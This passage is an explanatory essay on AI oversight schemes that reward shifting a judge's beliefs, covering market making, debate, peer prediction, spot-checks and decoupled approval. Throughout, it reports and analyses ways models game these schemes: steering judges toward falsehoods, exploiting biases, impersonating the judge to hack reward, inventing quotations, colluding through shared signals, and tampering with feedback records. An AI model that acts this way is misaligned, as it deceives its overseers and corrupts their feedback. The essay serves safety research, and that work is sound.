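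A model rewarded for the evaluator's certainty could also write an obviously broken program. The evaluator would reject it at once with complete confidence, and the model would earn the full bit. This strategy would not work if the model were rewarded for approval.

Targeting carries over more directly, because it does not depend on which way the belief moves. Any reward that depends on an individual observer's belief gives the agent a reason to learn what sways that observer. The model trained with Wan and colleagues' entropy reward pushed nearly every simulated student towards the same style. A model that could recognise which students were easily led could push only those students and ask the others what they preferred.

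## Oversight schemes that pay for changing a judge's belief

A judge who rates one answer at a time, as evaluators in RLHF often do, hears no opposing argument. Several proposals for overseeing AI still base the reward on a judge's belief but add another participant, such as an opponent, a forecaster or a second witness. The resulting competition or comparison is meant to lead the judge to the truth on questions the judge could not settle alone.

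### A market in the judge's opinion

Hubinger (2020), in *AI safety via market making*, proposed training two models around one human judge. For a yes-or-no question, the *predictor* forecasts the probability that the judge will give to "yes" at the end of the procedure. The *trader* then writes whatever argument will change that forecast most. The predictor reads the argument and forecasts again, and the cycle repeats until the forecasts stop changing. Finally the judge reads all the arguments and gives a probability h. If pₜ is the forecast at step t, training minimises these two losses at each step:

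predictor: −h log pₜ − (1 − h) log(1 − pₜ)

trader: −|pₜ₊₁ − pₜ|

Suppose the question is whether a bridge is safe, and the predictor starts at 0.5. The trader presents a clean inspection report, the forecast rises to 0.9, and the trader earns 0.4. The trader then shows that the inspector never visited the bridge, the forecast falls to 0.2, and the trader earns 0.7. Nothing else moves the forecast, and the judge also ends at 0.2. Training pushes every forecast towards 0.2, including the one made before any argument. A well-trained predictor would give 0.2 at once, because that is the view the judge would reach after hearing everything relevant. The developers keep this predictor and discard the trader.

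The name comes from prediction markets, where a share in "yes" pays one dollar if the event happens. A person who can change the probability from the current price p to q earns, per dollar spent,

(q − p)/p by buying "yes" if q is higher, or (p − q)/(1 − p) by buying "no" if q is lower.

A stable price therefore suggests that no available argument would change it.

### How the market can go wrong

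Neither loss depends on whether the bridge is safe, so the scheme can reward a trader for steering the judge toward a false belief. If a false argument convinces the judge more than its refutation does, the forecasts settle on the falsehood. Hubinger accepts that such "deceptive equilibria" are possible and hopes that cross-examination will help. Each argument would come with a copy of the trader that wrote it, which the next version could question and inspect with interpretability tools. Exposing a lie moves the forecast, so a trader would be rewarded for exposing its own earlier lies. This works only for lies the trader can find and the judge can understand once they are pointed out.

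The trader can also generate its own noise. A judge might believe whichever argument came last, ending at 0.9 after an argument for "yes" and at 0.1 after one for "no". The trader would then earn more by arguing for "no" when the predictor's forecast before the last argument is above 0.5, and for "yes" when it is below. The only stable outcome is that the predictor forecasts 0.5, which would look like honest uncertainty, and the trader picks a side at random, earning 0.4 on every question regardless of the truth.

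The predictor faces a version of the dark-room problem because its loss is lowest when the judge is easy to predict. If its forecasts reach the judge, the predictor could lower its loss by making them come true. Hubinger proposes to address this by checking that both models are *myopic*, meaning that each minimises only its loss at the current step. The judge would do this checking with help from the predictor, which is itself one of the models being checked.

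The trader also needs to be myopic because it could otherwise earn more by delaying evidence. Suppose it holds a document that settles the question, and the predictor gives each answer a probability of 0.5. Showing the document moves the forecast to 0 or 1 and earns the trader 0.5. If the trader first shows a summary that is right 80% of the time, the forecast moves to 0.8 or 0.2 and the trader earns 0.3. Showing the document then earns the trader 0.2 with probability 0.8 or 0.8 with probability 0.2, an average of 0.32. The total is 0.62, even though the predictor updates exactly. A myopic trader shows the document immediately, because 0.5 is more than 0.3. Rewarding the square of each change would also remove the advantage of delay, since both plans would then earn 0.25 on average.

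Hubinger reports that Katja Grace had earlier suggested paying a liar for changing one's mind, and that Paul Christiano judged the idea unworkable because a patient liar would split information into tiny pieces. The scheme therefore needs a myopic model, which Hubinger counts as an advantage. Inspectors would only have to detect whether a model plans over several steps at all, which he expects to be easier than measuring how far ahead it plans.

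A comment below the post raises a different objection, that the judge must reach the answer from the arguments alone. Suppose the question is the sum of 1,024 numbers and the judge can check only one addition at a time. Two debaters can dispute one half of the list, then one half of that half, and isolate an error in about ten steps. A judge in the market has no reason to trust a claim about half the list, so the trader must show about a thousand additions. The judge could accept the predictor's own answer for each half, but early in training those answers may be wrong, and the errors could reinforce one another.

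There is little experimental evidence on any of this. Holmes's *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making* (2024) showed that open-weight language models can play the market-making roles, but it did not implement the training step that would create the incentives. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) applies market making to groups of language models and also presents step-by-step myopia as a key intended advantage.

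### Debate and the single persuader

In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable models argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge. In the zero-sum version, one debater's gain is the other's loss, so the pair cannot increase their combined reward by moving the judge's belief back and forth. Debate is usually compared with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises three earlier studies that found judges less accurate with consultancy than with debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Many of the human judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

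In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked 507 people about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, with three turns of up to 100 words each. The judges chose between two statements before and after the debate. The table gives the percentage who chose correctly. The AI judges in the table received no instructions about what to believe.

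| Judge | Debate, before → after | Single persuader, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3 → 57.6 | 51.3 → 48.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 → 90.4 | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 → 96.0 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 → 79.0 | 84.4 → 76.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3 → 47.5 | – |

The improvement among people is statistically significant, but those who saw a debate happened to start below the 50% expected from guessing. More than half of their 16-point gain only brought them up to that level. They finished nine points ahead of those who faced a single persuader, a much smaller gap than the difference between the two groups' changes.

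Pooling the judgments helped more than discussing them. When Carro and colleagues combined people's answers into group votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. In a separate condition, accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2% among people who discussed the debate afterwards.

The researchers also instructed some AI judges to hold a true or false general belief about each topic. Among Claude Sonnet 4 judges with the false belief, debate lowered accuracy from 13% to 8%, while a single persuader raised it from 11% to 21%. A model told what to believe may be following instructions, so this result is weaker evidence of how models that are actually mistaken would respond.

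A debater could learn to exploit human judges' weaknesses. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports experiments in which 121 of 196 judgments favoured the debater whose argument relied on a bias. Judges whose written comments alluded to the bias sided with that debater in 8 of 13 cases, about as often as other judges. Judges who looked for inconsistencies sided with that debater in only 2 of 8 cases, which is encouraging, but eight cases are too few to establish that the habit protects people.

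### When a critic helps

A persuader that must defend a wrong answer half the time is a weak baseline to compare debate against. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) therefore let one model write a solution and argue for it sincerely, then tested whether adding a critic, which could agree or disagree, improved a weaker model's verdict. The tasks were programming problems and grid puzzles with known answers. The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions.

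The critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of debater and judge, and made no measurable difference in the other two. Where it helped, judges endorsed 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions. Endorsing a wrong solution is the error that matters most in training because it rewards that solution. Further rounds of rebuttal produced no measurable improvement.

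In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less often once a critic had spoken, treating the critic's view as testimony. The successful pairings were also the most capable, and five pairings are too few to separate these explanations. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, an updated account by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal that adds mathematics, describes the condition for success as a minimum level of judge ability.

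*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested a procedure in which two models work through their disagreement together. The procedure beat debate by 6.3% with the weakest judge but lost to it by 3.7% and 2.8% with stronger judges, so judges apparently need some skill to learn from a dispute.

### Training models to win

None of those debaters had trained against their judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics problems, using the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. In the baseline, the judge read only the solution, and the model's reward was the share of eight votes that accepted it. In the debate version, the same model also wrote critiques, which were rewarded by the share of votes that did not accept the solution.

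Without a critic, reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The model learned to insert commentary that impersonated the judge or an opponent. This commentary appeared in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed informative for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers, and held up as training continued. Part of the stability may come from slower training, since the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and spent only half of each batch on solutions.

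The critics did not become honest. Their usual prompt told them to confirm correct solutions, but the reward was only for rejections, and by late training they rarely conceded. In early experiments without a word limit, the critics wrote at length and won on almost every problem because the judge favoured longer text. With a deliberately weakened judge, they invented quotations from the solution. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads players to exploit the judge unless designers restrict them. Their 150-word limit prevented this, but it can also keep a critic from explaining a subtle error.

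Another experiment used the true answers to reward the critic for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The critic improved only slowly, although it learned to classify solutions reasonably well when the researchers trained it to do so itself. The difficulty of convincing this judge held it back, and a truthful debater would face the same difficulty.

### Paying reports for predicting other reports

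*Peer prediction* does not ask a judge whether a report is good. It pays a report for the information it gives about other people's reports on the same question. In the version that Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply to language models, an *expert* model predicts one participant's answer, the target, with and without seeing another's, the source. The source earns

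log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer).

If the expert's probabilities are right, the average payment is the mutual information between the two answers.

Suppose two participants each read their own 80% accurate sensor of the hidden bit. Their readings agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The source earns log₂(0.68/0.5) = 0.444 bits when they agree and loses 0.644 bits when they disagree, for an average gain of 0.096 bits. The table shows what other strategies earn, first when the expert knows what both participants are doing and then when the expert assumes that both report their readings.

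| Source's report | Target's report | Expert knows the strategies | Expert assumes honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its reading | Its reading | 0.096 | 0.096 |
| Its reading, reversed one time in ten | Its reading | 0.061 | 0.056 |
| The opposite of its reading | Its reading | 0.096 | −0.296 |
| Always 1 | Its reading | 0 | −0.100 |
| Always 1 | Always 1 | 0 | 0.444 |
| A coin that both can see | The same coin | 1 | 0.444 |

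In the first four rows, the source's report depends only on its own reading. By the data-processing inequality, the report cannot contain more information about the target's report than the reading did, so no entry in the third column exceeds 0.096. *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (2026) applies the same principle to scores for written text. The principle guards against loss of information but not against false reports, because a participant who always reports the opposite loses nothing if the expert knows to reverse the reports.

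Using the shared coin earns ten times as much as honesty, though the coin carries no information about the box. The inequality does not cover this case, because the coin links the two reports in a way that the readings did not. Robertson and Koyejo (2025) acknowledge in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* that their guarantee can fail when agents add "shared but unhelpful overlap". For example, two summaries of an article could overlap more, but be worse, because both include every minor detail.

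Qiu and colleagues prove that if everyone shares the same prior, honest reporting is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher reward. Their model excludes the coin by making each report depend only on the participant's private answer. In one experiment, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers, then trained it on pairs of answers ranked by peer prediction. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Training on the direct verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge worked less well.

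The method also became better at detecting deception as the expert became weaker relative to the participants. The paper's explanation is that an expert who cannot solve a problem has to rely on the other answers, so a misleading one does more damage to its predictions. The method loses this advantage when the expert is strong. With a seven-billion-parameter expert, peer prediction scores had a correlation of −0.16 with correctness, compared with 0.24 for a judge of the same size. The correlation between average score and accuracy also varied by subject, from 0.80 across areas of mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

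In some of these tests, deceptive participants benefited from agreeing with each other. With four participants and one seven-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers earned higher rewards than honest ones when at least half of the participants were deceptive. A much smaller expert was more resistant, though results were mixed when three of the four participants were deceptive.

Robertson and Koyejo replaced the probability calculation with a simpler test, in which a model judges whether two texts come from the same source. Their score is the share of genuine pairs the model recognises plus the share of mismatched pairs it rejects, minus one. They tested it on translations, summaries and peer reviews, some written by models instructed to distort the content or make little effort. On one set of summaries, they also altered the texts superficially, for example by inserting tags or changing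 letter case. The score still separated faithful from problematic texts with an AUC of 0.71 to 0.76, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. When asked to judge quality instead, the same model had an AUC of 0.54 to 0.67 with the source text and about 0.5 without it.

All four alterations raised the average score, by 0.03 to 0.11, although none added information about the source. This is a mild form of the shared coin, because the same surface patterns appeared in both texts. The researchers did not test agents that deliberately maximise this overlap.

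### Checking some answers against the truth

Rewarding accuracy once the truth is known can remove the incentive to steer the estimator, even if only some questions are checked. Suppose a program normally rewards the fall in the estimator's entropy, but checks a random share c of questions and rewards those for the improvement in log score against the true answer instead. Three honest readings of the hidden bit yield an average reward of 0.594 bits whether or not the question is checked. Three forged readings yield 0.885 bits unchecked and −2.022 bits checked, or 0.885 − 2.907c on average. Honest readings therefore yield a higher average reward once c exceeds about 10%.

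This works only if the agent cannot tell which questions the program will check. Questions whose answers never come out are often easy to recognise, and agents can learn such distinctions in training, as the chatbots did when they learned to encourage only susceptible users. Checking also does not stop an agent from making its own forecast true, as with the bank, or from gaining real but trivial information by throwing dice.

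### Separate scorers and retrained scorers

Keeping the scorer separate from the policy stops training from changing the scorer, but an agent can still steer the scores, as Wan and colleagues' entropy tutor did. Kenton and colleagues' generator also fooled a separate, frozen judge.

Retraining the scorer is meant to close loopholes as agents find them. In one case, an updated confidence scorer stopped a model from padding its answers with solved problems. Suppose half of the last generation's sensor readings were random forgeries, and the designer refits the estimator to those readings using the true bits. The estimator now treats a reading as 65% reliable, so a forgery earns 0.066 bits instead of 0.278. But an honest reading also earns only 0.066 bits, and the next generation can forge in some new way.

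Without the true bits, the designer has no independent target for refitting. Yang and colleagues warn that policies and evaluators may then adapt to each other while performance on independent criteria stagnates or declines. In debate training, the judge stays fixed and the critic adapts. The critic's adaptation seems to matter, since preliminary runs with a frozen critic did no better than runs without one.

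### Decoupled approval

An agent can also interfere with the judge's feedback directly, for example by altering the program that records it. *Decoupled approval* defends against this by drawing two actions independently from the agent's policy, carrying out one, and asking the judge about the other.

Suppose the judge gives an honest action 0.6 and would give tampering 0, but tampering, once carried out, makes the recorded approval 1 for anything. In ordinary training, tampering earns 1 and honesty 0.6. If the agent tampers with probability p, decoupling changes the average approval to

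tampering: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

honesty: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0.6 = 0.6 + 0.4p

Honesty earns more than tampering whenever the probability of tampering, p, is below 1, because the corrupted feedback benefits both actions equally. This protection can fail if the altered record shows approval only for tampering. Tampering then earns p and honesty earns 0.6(1 − p), so an agent that already tampers more than 37.5% of the time will learn to tamper more.

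Decoupling does not help against a persuasive falsehood, because the judge must read the answer to rate it, and the answer itself is what misleads the judge. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiments would have made the same mistakes with decoupling.

### Short horizons with approval

Reinforcement learning normally credits an action with rewards that arrive later, so an agent can learn to influence a judge now to get more reward later. Short-horizon training with approval instead rewards each action only for its immediate result and an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be.

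Suppose an agent can spend its first turn either flattering the judge or checking a calculation. Flattery raises the rating of its final answer to 0.9 and checking raises it to 0.7, so ordinary training favours flattery. With a short horizon, the final rating does not count towards the first turn's reward. If an overseer then scores flattery 0.2 and checking 0.7, training favours checking.

The agent can still include flattery in its final answer. Kenton and colleagues' generator needed only one turn to impersonate the judge, so shortening its horizon would not have prevented this. Approval also limits what the agent can usefully learn, because training will not reinforce a helpful but unusual first step if the overseer cannot see why it would help.

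### A predictor with no stake in its effects

All the safeguards above restrain a system that earns reward by affecting someone. A more radical design is a predictor that estimates how likely statements are to be true, given the evidence, and is never rewarded in training for the consequences of its answers. People could consult it directly or use it to assess another system's proposed actions. Training would give it no incentive to flatter a judge, because its training doesn't use judges' reactions.

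Training a predictor only for accuracy can reward it for influencing outcomes, because a forecast can make itself true. Hubinger distinguishes a predictor that answers as though its output had no influence from one that chooses outputs that will come true. To get the first kind, developers must train on outcomes that the predictor's answers did not affect, which becomes harder as more people use the predictor.

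Selection can also restore the incentive, even if no training step has rewarded a forecaster for its effects. If developers compare several forecasters of bank failures and keep the one with the best record, they will favour one that causes panics over one that is just as accurate but leaves the outcome uncertain.

Another objection is that a user can ask the predictor how likely each of a thousand plans is to succeed, then carry out the one it rates highest. The predictor and the search together behave like an agent, and the search tends to select plans that the predictor overrates, just as an agent rewarded for information gain chose the sensor whose reliability the estimator overstated.

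The predictor must also learn what is true from data that is mostly human writing. A model that fits this data well may instead estimate what a person would say, which differs from the truth on the questions people get wrong. Market making avoids this ambiguity only by using the judge's opinion as its target.
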